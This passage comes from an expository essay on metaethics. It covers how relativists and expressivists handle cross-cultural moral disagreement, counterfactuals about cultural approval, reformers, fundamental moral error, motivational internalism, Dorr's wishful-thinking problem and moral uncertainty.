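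For Ana and Ben, who are both human, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The average ratings for the Amazonian tribe, 4.4 and 4.7, are slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole leaned towards saying that one speaker must be incorrect. The average fell below the midpoint only with extraterrestrials, and not in every experiment. Each participant also answered only one question, so the results don't show how many individuals would have given both answers.

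Khoo and Knobe argue that participants' answers might reveal how "wrong" works even if the participants are mistaken about morality and there is only one correct moral code. Similarly, someone might think that one person could truly say "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" while a person elsewhere truly denied it. Whoever thought this would be mistaken about physics but would understand the word "here" well. Khoo and Knobe also consider whether participants took "incorrect" to mean "unjustified", and reply that people in an earlier study called a justified but false claim incorrect.

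Khoo and Knobe's own explanation is that an assertion is a proposal about what the people in a conversation are to accept. If one friend says "Let's get a coffee" and another says "No, let's get a beer," the proposals are incompatible although neither is false. Jim and his opponent are likewise making incompatible proposals about which moral norms to adopt. Khoo and Knobe hold that as long as the people in the conversation haven't settled on any norms, what Jim and his opponent say is neither true nor false. This differs from the usual relativist claim that both are right, but both views allow that neither is mistaken.

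The results are awkward for any theory on which the meaning of "wrong" guarantees that one speaker is mistaken. Khoo and Knobe include expressivism among these theories when it is combined with a minimalist account of truth, since minimalists also hold that "Dylan did something wrong" and its negation can't both be true. Truth relativism seems to face the same problem, because any single moral code makes one of the two sentences false. Expressivists could reply that participants took the question to be about mistakes of fact, and that speakers who agree about what Dylan did have made none. But two speakers from the same culture who agree about what Dylan did haven't made a mistake of fact either, and participants were more inclined to say that one of those two must be incorrect.

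## Could a whole culture be wrong?

Ana thinks that Ben's whole culture is wrong about the rite. She could also wonder whether her own culture is wrong about something, or whether it would be if it changed. A common test for theories of moral meaning is a sentence about such a change:

If our culture approved of torturing babies, it would not be wrong.

Nearly everyone rejects this. The babies would suffer just as much, and approval would only mean that nobody stepped in to help them.

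Simple relativism makes it true that if our culture's code permitted torturing babies, doing so would not be wrong. If "wrong" means "forbidden by our culture's code", this is the trivial claim that if our code permitted torturing babies, it would not forbid it. In *Non-Descriptive Relativism*, Bedke makes the same point about individual speakers. If "wrong" described what I morally oppose, then stepping on gouty toes would not be wrong if I didn't oppose it. Bedke calls such consequences "repugnant".

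Some sentences of this form may well be true, though, such as "If our culture approved of belching at the table, it would not be wrong." Belching is wrong, if at all, only because it offends people. A good theory should reject the sentence about torture without rejecting the one about belching.

### Holding the code fixed

Relativists can repair their theory by tying "wrong" to the code the speaker's culture actually has. If English speakers had used "green" for the colour of blood, grass would still have been green, because we describe that imagined situation using "green" with its actual meaning. On the repaired theory, "wrong" also keeps its actual meaning when we imagine people with other attitudes.

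Bedke does this for individual speakers with Kaplan's operator "dthat", which makes a phrase contribute only what it actually picks out. "X is wrong" then means that X has dthat(a property the speaker morally opposes in action). The "if" clause describes a situation in which the speaker doesn't mind people stepping on gouty toes. In the main clause, "wrong" still picks out the features that the speaker actually opposes, and stepping on gouty toes has those features in that situation too.

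For cultures, write N(*w*) for the code that our culture has in a possible situation *w*, and N(@) for the code it actually has. The two theories then differ as follows:

- Simple relativism: X would be wrong in *w* if and only if N(*w*) forbids X as it is in *w*.
- Actual-code relativism: X would be wrong in *w* if and only if N(@) forbids X as it is in *w*.

In the situation where our culture approves of torturing babies, N(*w*) permits the torture but N(@) still forbids it, so the sentence about torture is false on the actual-code theory. The sentence about belching can still be true, because if N(@) forbids belching only when it offends people, it permits belching where nobody minds.

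Dreier's contextualism gives the same result, since the speaker's present code fixes the property that "wrong" stands for. Truth relativists don't need a special operator, because an "if" clause changes the situation under discussion but not who is assessing it. The repair helps agent relativists less. They can judge Ana's people by the code those people actually have, but they must judge Ben's people by the code of Ben's culture, which permits the rite. They no longer have to say that our approval would make torture permissible, but they still have to say that culture B's approval does.

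Critics object even to the versions that give Ana the answer she wants. People in the changed culture would say "Torturing babies is not wrong," and for a contextualist this would be true, because their code determines what they mean. Nobody minds saying the same of people who call blood "green", since they are just using the word differently. But relativists can't dismiss the moral case so easily if they hold that the changed people use "wrong" by the same rule as we do, and use it to decide what to do to babies.

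Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, thinks that the actuality operator does not solve the main problem with relativism. If Caligula's guards killed him, whether they did the right thing seems to depend on Caligula, the guards and what else they could have done, not on the opinions of someone living two thousand years later. An actual-code relativist can agree with much of this. If Ana's code permits killing a tyrant when nothing else will stop him, the facts about Caligula make the killing permissible. Her attitudes only explain why her word "permissible" picks out killings of that kind.

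Sepielli credits Jared Riggs with an objection that is harder to answer. Riggs was criticising Sharon Street, who argues that if moral truth depends on our attitudes, we can explain why those attitudes tend to be correct. Riggs pointed out that, on such a view, any other attitudes nature or upbringing had given us would have been correct too. The repair lets Ana condemn the changed culture, but it doesn't make that culture any worse than hers at finding moral truths.

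### The expressivist's answer

Expressivists treat the sentence about torture as a moral judgment about an imagined case. In 1984, Blackburn discussed a similar sentence, which says that kicking dogs would be right if we felt differently about it. Anyone who says this endorses an outlook in which the attitude to kicking dogs depends on how people feel about it. Most of us reject that outlook because we object to kicking dogs because of what it does to the dogs. Ana rejects the sentence about torture for a similar reason. In Gibbard's terms, her norms forbid torture in both the imagined situation and the actual one.

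This is very close to actual-code relativism, since both theories let the "if" clause change the facts while the speaker's norms stay the same. They differ over what to say about the people of the changed culture:

| View | Ana on "If our culture approved of torturing babies, it would not be wrong" | "Torturing babies is not wrong", said in the changed culture |
|---|---|---|
| Simple relativism | True | True |
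| Contextualism, with the actual code | False | True |
| Truth relativism | False assessed from Ana's culture | False assessed from Ana's culture, true assessed from the changed one |
| Expressivism | Ana rejects it | Ana rejects it |

On the minimalist view of truth, calling the changed people's claim true would mean agreeing with it. Ana doesn't agree with it, so expressivism doesn't require her to say that they are right.

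Ana may only have expressed one more attitude, without making the wrongness of torture independent of our attitudes. Someone in the changed culture could say, "Torturing babies would be permissible even if everyone came to disapprove of it." She would be claiming the same independence for the opposite view, and the expressivist's theory of meaning gives no reason to side with Ana over her.

Expressivists reply that a theory of meaning shouldn't settle which side is right. It explains what Ana is doing when she thinks torture is wrong. What *makes* torture wrong is a moral question, and the answer is the baby's pain. "It's wrong because we disapprove of it" is a bad answer, and an expressivist can reject it as firmly as anyone.

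This reply answers the charge that expressivists make torture wrong only because people disapprove of it. But realists also want an explanation of why Ana's attitude is correct and the changed culture's isn't, and the explanation can't rely on Ana's attitudes. Expressivists can't provide this, and they doubt that anyone can. So they can say that torture would be wrong whatever we thought, but only as part of a moral outlook they share with Ana.

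### The reformer

Besides imagined cultures, relativists face the difficulty that people criticise their own cultures all the time. *Cultural Relativism* (Tilley, 2000) describes a culture whose norms prescribe racial discrimination and a man who peacefully resists them and inspires others to join him. For an agent relativist who goes by prevailing norms, the man is a wrongdoer rather than a reformer, because he acts against his culture's norms.

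Appraiser relativists have similar trouble when the reformer says, "Racism accords with the norms of my culture, but it's not right." His claim is false by those norms. If "right" meant "in accord with the norms of my culture", he would also be contradicting himself, and Tilley thinks he clearly isn't. A contextualist can avoid the contradiction by denying that the two phrases have the same meaning, but the claim would still be false.

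If the man wins over his people, the code changes and his claim that racism isn't right becomes true. Until then, he is persuading people of something false. Truth relativists can soften this result, because later generations will assess his words by their own code and say that he was right all along. But if the relevant code is the prevailing one, nobody in his culture could correctly have said that he was right at the time.

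Relativists usually answer that a culture's code consists of its basic standards and what they imply, whether or not people have noticed. Another of Tilley's examples shows how this helps. In one culture, people burn each family's first-born child alive at the age of two because they believe that nothing else will reduce the number of plagues. A woman who studies disease discovers that the burnings make no difference. If the norm of burning first-borns itself determines what is right, her discovery has no bearing on whether the burnings are wrong, which is absurd. But if the culture's basic standard is to cause suffering only when this prevents something worse, the burnings were wrong by its own code even before her discovery, and everybody had been mistaken.

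So relativists can say that a whole culture is wrong about a particular practice. Many real reforms fit this pattern, as when a society officially committed to equality repeals discriminatory laws. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the most important reformers often want to change their society's ideals. The American and French revolutionaries, for example, articulated new egalitarian values. A caste system may follow from its society's ideals, and a reformer who rejects those ideals can't argue against the system by appealing to what they imply.

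Relativists can allow for such a person in several ways, but each has a drawback. One is to define a society's authoritative standards as those its reasonable and well-informed members would accept. A reformer could then reject standards that people accept only because they are misinformed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why only members of the society should count. If the standards were instead those that all reasonable and well-informed people would accept, they might be the same for every culture, and the theory would no longer be relativist.

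Another option is to base the code on an agreement, as Harman does. But if a few people held most of the power when the agreement was made, the others may have accepted it only out of prudence, and a reformer can deny that it morally binds those others. It is also unclear why people should keep their agreements unless they have already agreed to keep them.

A third possibility is to stop tying moral truth to the prevailing norms. An American relativist can then criticise factory farming from the standpoint of a utilitarian who wants to minimise unnecessary suffering, even if most Americans don't share that standpoint. This lets a reformer criticise her culture's norms, but it also lets a neighbour who wants to bring back slavery condemn abolition from his own standpoint. It also gives culture little role in the theory.

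Tilley mentions a looser form of relativism, on which no moral judgment is valid for every culture, but a culture's prevailing norms need not determine which judgments are valid for it. Suppose that Claire buys veal, as her culture's norms allow, and later decides that buying it was wrong. On the looser view, she could be right. But the view doesn't specify what would make her right, so we can't use it to determine whether any particular reformer is right.

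### One person, two codes

Suppose Rosa is pregnant. She belongs to a church whose code forbids abortion and to a nation whose code permits it. Whether an abortion would be wrong for her seems to depend on which group's code applies to her, but she belongs to both groups.

Appealing to basic standards won't settle the matter, since the church and the nation may have different ones. A relativist could consistently say that an abortion is wrong relative to one code and not wrong relative to the other, but Rosa already knows that and still has to decide what to do. Letting the context determine the code, as it determines the standard for "tall", doesn't help much either. "Abortion is wrong" might then be true when Rosa says it at church and false when she says it at a town meeting, although she is thinking about the same pregnancy both times.

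If the group that counts is the one Rosa identifies with most, then her own commitments are decisive, and a theory about cultures becomes a theory about individuals. Dividing cultures into smaller groups has the same result. Many cultures contain communities that disagree about abortion, euthanasia or the treatment of animals, and if each community has its own moral truths, the groups can become very small.

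The move to individuals removes the question of which group counts, which some relativists might welcome, but it also gives up the idea that people share moral truth. Many relativists consider that idea an advantage of their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Individuals also sometimes think that their own values have been mistaken. Relativism therefore has no satisfactory answer for Rosa. Any rule that picks one of her groups would itself be morally controversial, because a priest and a judge would probably pick different ones.

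### Was abolition progress?

Most people think the abolition of slavery in the United States was moral progress. If slavery was permissible by the standards Americans accepted before the Civil War and impermissible by those they accepted afterwards, a relativist can say that American morality changed, but it is less clear that she can say it improved.

Relativists can again appeal to basic standards to explain how a whole culture could be wrong. Americans argued against slavery long before the Civil War, and people may have made progress by accepting what their existing values implied. Defenders of slavery used to argue that black people were less than fully human. Someone who held this false belief could also accept that all men are created equal, and by that standard slavery was already wrong.

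This answer works only where opponents of a practice could appeal to standards that its defenders already held. It may not work for the many ancient societies that enslaved prisoners of war without believing them to be less than human. The answer also assumes that we know whose standards made up the American code. If the standards of the enslaved people counted too, it is doubtful that the code ever permitted slavery, and relativists then need a way to decide how much each group's standards count.

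The more general answer is to judge progress from one's own standpoint, an approach that some philosophers, following Richard Rorty, call "ethnocentric". Relativists who value freedom and equality can call abolition progress because it brought more of both. They deny only that it was progress independently of any standpoint.

But a change in a culture's basic standards nearly always looks like progress by the new standards and decline by the old ones. If the United States had lost its belief in equality instead, people raised afterwards could have called that progress and been right by their own standards. Relativists can accept this consequence, but most people who praise abolition mean more than that it brought society closer to their own values.

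Learning from other cultures raises the same problem. When people decide a foreign practice is better than their own, their existing standards may explain why. If they adopt new basic standards, a relativist can say they have changed their minds but has trouble saying they have learned something.

### "I may be deeply mistaken"

Expressivists find these three cases easier, because they can say whatever an ordinary moral speaker would want to say about each. The reformer disapproves of what his culture accepts, and its norms don't make his claim false. Rosa is torn between two attitudes and has to make up her mind. Calling abolition progress expresses a preference for the society that followed it.

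Self-doubt is harder for non-cognitivists to explain, and Blackburn called expressions of it "the hardest context of all" for his kind of theory. "Ben is mistaken about the rite" can express Ana's disagreement with Ben, but "I may be mistaken" can't express her disagreement with herself. Gamester (2022) explains in *Fallibility without Facts* that minimalism about truth doesn't help either. If "It is true that eating meat is wrong" only restates "Eating meat is wrong", it gives Ana no way to express the thought that her view may not be true.

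He proposed an answer in 1998. He admires certain qualities in people who make moral judgments, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He sees that other people form bad opinions because they lack some of these qualities, and that it would be "unpardonably smug" to think this couldn't happen to him. On this account, when Ana says that she may be mistaken about eating meat, she means that her disapproval may be due to a defect of this kind, and that she might give it up if she improved.

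The improvements have to count as improvements by Ana's own standards, but those standards can change too. Blackburn borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair their ship at sea, standing on one part to work on another. In the same way, Ana can use some of her values to examine the rest. Gamester describes this as a series of steps, each an improvement by the standards she holds when she takes it. Her judgment is *stable* if she would keep it through every such series, and to worry that she is mistaken is to worry that it isn't stable.

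This covers much of what people mean by being deeply mistaken, and it applies to whole cultures too. Ana's people, who brand babies at the naming feast, might stop approving of it if they paid more attention to what it does to the babies. Ana can worry about this even if the branding fits every standard they now accept, because improvement might lead them to give up some of those standards too.

In 2007 Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, granted that Blackburn's account explains many of our worries about moral error. He argued that it breaks down over *fundamental* error, which is a mistake that no improvement would remove. With Ana and Ben, the argument goes roughly like this:

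1. Ben's approval of the rite may be stable. However much he improved by his own standards, he would still approve.
2. Ana can nevertheless think that he is mistaken, because she disapproves of the rite.
3. Ana's disapproval may be stable too. But on Blackburn's account, to think that she might be mistaken is to think that her judgment might not be stable. She therefore can't make sense of the thought that it might be both stable and mistaken.
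4. So Ana must think that other people can make a kind of mistake that she can't.

Ben can reason the same way about himself. Egan objects that each of them has to claim an immunity merely for being the speaker, and he applies Blackburn's phrase "unpardonably smug" to Blackburn's own theory.

### Can expressivists avoid the exemption?

Blackburn replied in 2009 that replacing a false belief with a true one is always an improvement, so no belief is both false and beyond improvement. This applies equally to Ana's beliefs and Ben's. But Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, objects that it makes the account circular. Blackburn explained moral error as what improvement would remove, and he now counts removing moral error as an improvement. The account therefore doesn't explain what Ana is thinking when she thinks she may be mistaken.

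Michael Ridge points to the difference between "would" and "could". I can think that my pen would fall if I dropped it and also that it could fail to fall, because I'm not certain it would. Ana can likewise think that her judgment would survive every improvement and also that it could fail to. Gamester replies that Egan asked about a different thought, "My judgment could be both stable and mistaken", and that Ridge has explained only "My judgment is stable, but it could be mistaken". Similarly, it makes sense to say that the pen would fall but could fail to, but not that it could both fall and not fall. Ana can still think that Ben's judgment could be both stable and mistaken, but she can't think this about her own.

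Other defenders accept the exemption but try to make it less embarrassing. James Lenman imagines "the Others", clever beings in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs seem strange and rather horrible to us. He sees no point in insisting that they are wrong and we are right, because he thinks questions of moral error arise among people who seek to live together in a moral community. This answer might work for beings in a remote galaxy, but Gamester asks what we should say if the Others came to Earth, and the same question arises for Ben, who already lives here.

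Horgan and Timmons note that it is often reasonable to keep an opinion when an equally well-placed person disagrees. But someone who does so can still admit that the other person might be right, and Egan objects that Ana can't admit this. Bex-Priestley goes further and defends the exemption, arguing that it fits ordinary moral thought and helps to answer radical moral scepticism.

 

Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is partly right. If Ben is less informed or less sensitive than Ana, she has a reason beyond being Ana to think him more prone to error. But if his outlook seems to her no worse than her own, she has no such reason. Gamester therefore proposes that a moral judgment is determinately correct only if every reasonable outlook, once improved, leads to it. Roughly, an outlook is reasonable if Ana would still consider it reasonable after improving her own. When reasonable outlooks lead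 to opposite judgments, neither judgment is determinately correct, and Ana and Ben are in the same position.

This removes the arbitrary exemption. But if Ana came to regard Ben's outlook as reasonable, and both their judgments were stable, she would have to stop saying that the rite is determinately wrong. She can avoid this only by finding fault with his outlook, perhaps with his insensitivity to the baby's pain.

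Gamester's theory still rules out the possibility that every reasonable outlook leads to the same mistake. Gamester answers that an expressivist can make sense of that possibility by supposing that expressivism is false. If there were moral facts of the kind realists believe in, even our most stable judgments might fail to match them. This may explain a philosopher's doubts, but people who have never heard of expressivism also wonder whether they are deeply mistaken about morality.

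Beddor starts from the word "might" instead. On one theory, "It might be raining" expresses some degree of confidence that it is raining, rather than describing anything. "I believe that eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken" then expresses a belief that falls short of certainty. Ana can also say, "Even if my belief would survive every improvement, it might be mistaken." She supposes that her belief is stable and, on that supposition, still gives some credence to the view that eating meat isn't wrong. This state of mind is coherent, and she can have it about her own beliefs as well as Ben's.

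The proposal also avoids a problem about meaning that Schroeder raised. Blackburn's account seems to equate "It might not be wrong to eat meat" with "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were an ideal judge". Expressivists deny that these sentences are equivalent without "might", so it would be odd if adding "might" to both made them equivalent.

Beddor still has to explain how an attitude can amount to being, say, 80% confident that eating meat is wrong. Strong disapproval can't be the answer because, as Michael Smith pointed out, a person can be very confident that an act is slightly wrong or only fairly confident that it is terribly wrong. Beddor builds on Andrew Sepielli's suggestion that how wrong an act seems to a person depends on how severe the blame is, while her confidence depends on how strongly she favours blaming people that much. Beddor replaces favouring with planning,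 partly because confidence should obey the laws of probability and it is doubtful that degrees of approval do. Of the replies to Egan, this one is closest to what people seem to mean when they say that they might be wrong, but it works only if plans can come in degrees that behave like probabilities.

Relativists face a version of Egan's question about cultures. A contextualist can say that Ana's or Ben's people are mistaken about what their basic standards imply, but not that the standards themselves are mistaken. Nobody is smug on this view, because no culture can be fundamentally wrong by its own code. For a truth relativist, Ana can call Ben's basic standards mistaken, but she can't say the same of her own culture's while she assesses by its code. Ben can likewise call Ana's standards mistaken but not his own, so the exemption that Egan found in the expressivist's first-person doubts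 also applies to whole cultures.

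## Does judging an act wrong move us to avoid it?

When Ana decides that the rite is wrong, she usually refuses invitations to take part, and she may try to stop it if she is there. If she said it was wrong and then joined in cheerfully, most people would doubt that she meant it. Factual beliefs are different, since nobody would doubt that she believed the rite began at dawn just because that belief didn't move her.

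Non-cognitivists base one of their main arguments on this difference:

1. Anyone who judges an act wrong necessarily has some motivation to avoid it.
2. No belief can motivate anyone by itself.
3. So judging an act wrong isn't just having a belief.

The first premise is a form of motivational internalism. It is compatible with other motives being stronger, as when Ana, out of fear, tells a lie she thinks is wrong. The second premise comes from David Hume. On the Humean theory, a motive always includes a desire, often together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Ana will go upstairs because she believes the bath is hot only if she wants a bath, and she could stop wanting one while still believing it is hot.

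Non-cognitivists need both premises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory can treat moral sentences as both stating facts and expressing attitudes, and explain motivation by the attitudes. Only the Humean premise rules out beliefs that motivate on their own, and some philosophers reject it. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that a person who sees that she will need something tomorrow can be moved by that thought alone to provide for it today. A Humean will say that she must also want her future needs met. Nagel answered that we credit her with this desire only because the thought moved her, so the desire doesn't explain her motivation.

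### The person who doesn't care

Suppose Max grew up with Ana. He agrees that torturing babies is wrong and judges difficult cases as well as she does, but he doesn't care. He would torture a baby for a small fee. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. If amoralists are possible, as David Brink and others think, the first premise and the simplest kind of emotivism are both false. That kind of emotivism holds that nobody can sincerely call an act wrong without disapproving of it, just as nobody can sincerely cheer for a team without favouring it.

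Hare answered that people like Max use "wrong" in inverted commas, to allude to what others judge wrong. That fits a cynic who repeats what respectable people say, but it fits less well if Max has concluded, from arguments nobody around him accepts, that eating meat is wrong, and still eats it without a qualm. His neighbours don't judge eating meat wrong, so he can't be alluding to their judgment.

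The comparison with apologising doesn't settle the matter either. Max's sentence may conventionally express disapproval that he doesn't feel, as an apology can express regret that the speaker doesn't feel. But someone who apologises without regret isn't sorry, so by analogy Max says that torture is wrong without thinking so. The dispute was about whether he can think so without feeling disapproval.

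Many internalists have therefore weakened the first premise:

| Version | Who has the motivation? | Could Max exist? | Can non-cognitivists explain the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Everyone who judges the act wrong | No | Easily, if the judgment is disapproval |
| Rational | Every rational person who judges it wrong | Yes, if he is irrational | With difficulty, because irrational people who make the judgment should have the attitude too |
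| Communal | Normal members of a community who judge it wrong | Yes, as an exception | Yes, as a fact about how the community uses the word |

Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith have defended rational versions, and Dreier, Horgan and Timmons communal ones. Hare's missionary example supports the communal version, because the missionary would translate the islanders' word for "good" the same way even if a few of them were indifferent. But Hare also thought that accepting a command addressed to oneself involves intending to obey it, a closer link to motivation than the example supports.

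The argument proves less if the link between moral judgment and motivation is weaker. If Max can judge torture wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it, the Humean premise no longer shows that his judgment isn't a belief. An expressivist can answer that attitudes sometimes fail to motivate people too. A severely depressed person may still be against torture but do nothing to prevent it, and Dreier describes a plan only as *ordinarily* a motivational state. So expressivism fits the weaker link well and may explain it better than its rivals do, but other theories could explain it too.

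Tresan (2009) draws another distinction, between whether a claim is necessarily true and what relation it describes. Necessarily, every passenger has a vehicle, because we call someone a passenger only if they are in one, but the vehicle isn't part of the passenger. Perhaps we likewise call a belief a moral judgment only if a suitable attitude accompanies it. Moral judgments would then necessarily come with motivation, even if they were ordinary beliefs and all the motivation came from the attitude. Tresan argues that the usual evidence for internalism supports only a version that lacks its supposed consequences for metaethics.

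### What the code forbids

Ben has studied Ana's culture, A, and knows that its code forbids torturing babies. But the code isn't his, so knowing this does little to move him to avoid the act. If "Torturing babies is wrong" means only that culture A's code forbids it, he can accept everything Ana says and still perform the rite.

In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian argues that relativists face a dilemma. They could make moral truth relative to circumstances, so that whether you ought to stop for a driver whose car has broken down depends, for example, on whether other people are around to help and whether you have an emergency of your own. But this presupposes an absolute principle about when anyone ought to stop, and relativists wanted to avoid absolute moral truths. If they instead make moral truth relative to codes, all anyone can say is that educating girls is right by one code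 and wrong by the Taliban's. Everyone can agree with both claims, because they describe the codes and recommend nothing. Boghossian concludes that this kind of relativism eliminates moral judgment instead of explaining it.

He also rejects the comparison with physics. When Einstein made simultaneity relative to a frame of reference, he was still describing how events are related. But a moral code is a set of views about right and wrong, so a statement about what it forbids describes those views rather than whether an act is wrong. Boghossian draws a parallel with phlogiston, the substance chemists once used to explain burning. "Phlogiston according to theory T" isn't a kind of phlogiston, only something theory T mentions.

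This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks that Ana is only reporting a code. But absolute moral facts wouldn't necessarily motivate people either, since Max accepts that torture is wrong without qualification and doesn't care. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes the related argument that the underlying problem with communities that have different evaluative words concerns action rather than truth or reference. A realist can reply that "normative" doesn't mean "motivating", and that the wrongness of torture gives Max a reason to refrain whether or not he cares. The relativist can also say that Ben has a reason to refrain, but only relative to a code he doesn't accept.

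Dreier thought that relativism best explained the link between moral judgment and motivation. He argued in *Internalism and speaker relativism* that if the link is conceptual, an account of what it is to accept a moral claim has to explain it. On his version of contextualism, the code is the speaker's own moral outlook, which includes the attitudes that motivate her. When the utilitarian Peter calls an act wrong, he says nothing about his motives, and Ben could accept what he says and feel nothing. But anyone who knows the rule for "wrong" can infer from Peter's choice of word that he is against such acts.

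Other context-dependent words work in a similar way. A man who sees in a mirror that somebody's coat is on fire may stay calm until he thinks, "*My* coat is on fire." He is thinking about the same coat and fire both times, but only the thought containing "my" makes him tear the coat off. Dreier holds that Peter's judgment is likewise a moral one because of how Peter thinks of the property he ascribes to the act, not because there is anything especially moral about the property itself. This answers Boghossian, because Ben can agree that the rite has the property Ana is talking about without thinking of that property the way he would if he called the rite wrong.

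The reply works because the code is the speaker's own. Some members of a culture may not be moved by its code, so a relativist who uses the culture's code can't apply Dreier's explanation to these dissenters. Max is a problem even for Dreier, because Max has no attitude that could determine what his "wrong" stands for. A speaker relativist could say that exceptional people like Max use the code of those around them, but then Max's unpopular judgment about meat is as puzzling as it was for Hare.

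Harman's relativism links moral judgment to motivation through the demands a group shares. He holds that to accept a moral demand is to intend to act on it, and that a relativist who makes a simple moral judgment presupposes that her hearers accept the same demands. Suppose Ana's people have agreed to give up branding babies, and she sees her cousin heat the iron. If she says "That's wrong", she need only mean "wrong for us", but her cousin will hear a reminder of a demand he already intends to meet, not just a description of their customs. Similarly, a chess player who is told "Bishops don't move like that" will take the move back, while a spectator who hears the same remark only learns a rule.

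Harman adds that a law, unlike a moral demand, can apply to people who have no reason to obey it. This explains how a relative judgment can guide action within a group. But Ana still can't properly say "That's wrong" to Ben without making clear whose code she is using.

Members of a group can also ask whether to go on living by its code. A relativist whom Sepielli quotes in *More on Relativism* says that asking what right and wrong depend on always raises the question of which standard is being discussed. For utilitarians, they depend on wellbeing, and for contractualists, on principles that people would accept under ideal conditions. This doesn't help someone who is choosing between those standards. An expressivist can say that this person is deciding which standard to adopt. The expressivist can also say that when Ana tells Ben the rite is wrong, she is urging him to adopt an attitude that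 would keep him from the rite.

### Edgar and the souls of liars

Expressivists pay for this advantage when people reason from moral premises to factual conclusions, as Ana did when she inferred that the priest would refuse to perform the rite. The puzzle comes from Dorr (2002), in *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking*. In his original case, a man named Edgar considers this argument:

- If lying is wrong, the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.
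- Lying is wrong.
- So the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.

Patterson (2023), in *Avoid Avoiding the Wishful Thinking Problem*, sets out the case in three stages. At first, Edgar thinks that lying isn't wrong, but he accepts from a reliable source that if lying is wrong, the souls of liars will be punished. He has no view about what happens to liars, and no grounds for one. Then he reads some moral philosophy and becomes convinced, with good reason, that lying is wrong. Finally, he infers that the souls of liars will be punished. This belief seems perfectly rational at the third stage, though it would have been irrational at the first. But if expressivists are right, the only thing Edgar gained between those stages was an attitude.

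As with the priest, a valid argument doesn't settle whether to accept its conclusion or drop a premise. Schroeder (2009), in *How Not to Avoid Wishful Thinking*, gives the example of someone who says "If the moon is made of green cheese, I'm a billy goat." If she finds out that it is, she should drop the conditional. Schroeder presents the problem for expressivists as a dilemma. They can deny that Edgar's inference is rational, which condemns ordinary reasoning, or accept it, which seems to allow people to form beliefs about the world on the basis of something like a desire.

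Most replies try to find Edgar some other evidence. David Enoch suggested that Edgar can notice that he disapproves of lying, then reason from "If I disapprove of lying, the souls of liars will be punished", which contains no moral words. Enoch defends this conditional for a case where Edgar has learned from experience that wrong acts are punished. Every act Edgar counted as wrong was also one he disapproved of, so his experience also supports the generalisation that acts he disapproves of are punished. Schroeder replies that by this method anyone could collect evidence that acts are wrong exactly when they disapprove of them, which nobody should believe. Edgar might also be mistaken about his own attitudes, perhaps because he trusts a bad psychotherapist.

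James Lenman looked for the extra evidence in Edgar's reasons for accepting the premises. In his example, Derek never breaks the Ten Commandments. Suppose we think an act is wrong if and only if it breaks a Commandment, and that looking at a woman with lust breaks one. We can then infer that lustful looks are wrong, and that if they are wrong, Derek never gives them. It follows that he never gives them. But we could have reached that conclusion without mentioning wrongness, since Derek never breaks the Commandments and lustful looks break them.

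Lenman claims that every rational inference of this kind has such a second route. Schroeder objects that this would be true only if people derived all their moral judgments from a complete theory of which acts are wrong, and few people have one. Patterson adds that a second route doesn't help Edgar unless he takes it. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty, but if she believes he is guilty because she dislikes his face, her belief isn't justified. Edgar bases his belief on the judgment that lying is wrong, and expressivists have to defend that step.

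They might do better to defend it directly. Schroeder observes that in true wishful thinking a person believes something because she wants it to be so. Edgar may not want liars to be punished at all, and may even be a liar himself who dreads the conclusion. His belief also depends on the conditional, and we can't tell whether combining that conditional with an attitude is irrational until expressivists explain what state of mind the conditional expresses. For a related reason, Guan denies in *The Wishful Thinking Problem* that Dorr's problem is independent of Geach's.

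Even so, Schroeder expects an account of evidence for moral judgments to be among the hardest parts of expressivism to work out. Van Roojen is optimistic that expressivists can provide one, but thinks they would lose an argument for their view by doing so. If an attitude can respond to evidence and support beliefs about the afterlife, it behaves much like a belief, and the Humean contrast between beliefs and motivating states looks less secure. Hybrid theories avoid the problem, because on them Edgar acquires an ordinary belief along with the attitude.

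### Confidence and importance

Smith raised another difficulty in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002). Moral judgments vary in certitude, robustness and importance, as listed in Lenman's *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (2003). Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgment, robustness is how stable that confidence is when she gets new information, and importance is how much she thinks is at stake. Desires seem to vary only in strength and stability. If strength corresponds to importance and stability to robustness, no feature of desires is left to correspond to certitude.

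A toy calculation shows why certitude needs a place of its own. Let us score wrongness from 0 to 100 and assume that Ana's reluctance is her confidence multiplied by the score:

| Act | Ana's confidence that it is wrong | How wrong it would be | Reluctance now | Reluctance if she became certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a small promise | 90% | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Buying eggs | 30% | 30 | 9 | 30 |

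Ana is equally reluctant to buy eggs and to break a promise, but she has much more reason to read about egg farming than to think further about promises. A theory based only on how reluctant she is leaves out this difference. Certitude can't be defined as stability either, because a person can stay evenly divided about abortion for thirty years, whatever she reads. If moral judgments are beliefs, the puzzle doesn't arise, since Ana believes to degree 0.3 that buying eggs is wrong, and how wrong it would be is part of what she believes.

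Lenman and Michael Ridge answer by adding a belief about roughly what an idealised adviser or an improved version of oneself would favour. Ana's certitude is then her confidence in that belief. But she can also be unsure whether the adviser's preferences are the right guide, and the added belief doesn't explain that doubt.

Others look for more structure in the attitude itself. Sepielli did this with his proposal about degrees of favouring blame, which Beddor adapted. *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli 2012) argues that any non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem will also have enough structure to answer Smith. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson object to how Sepielli converts degrees of favouring into degrees of confidence, because confidence has a maximum of 100% and it isn't obvious that favouring has a maximum.

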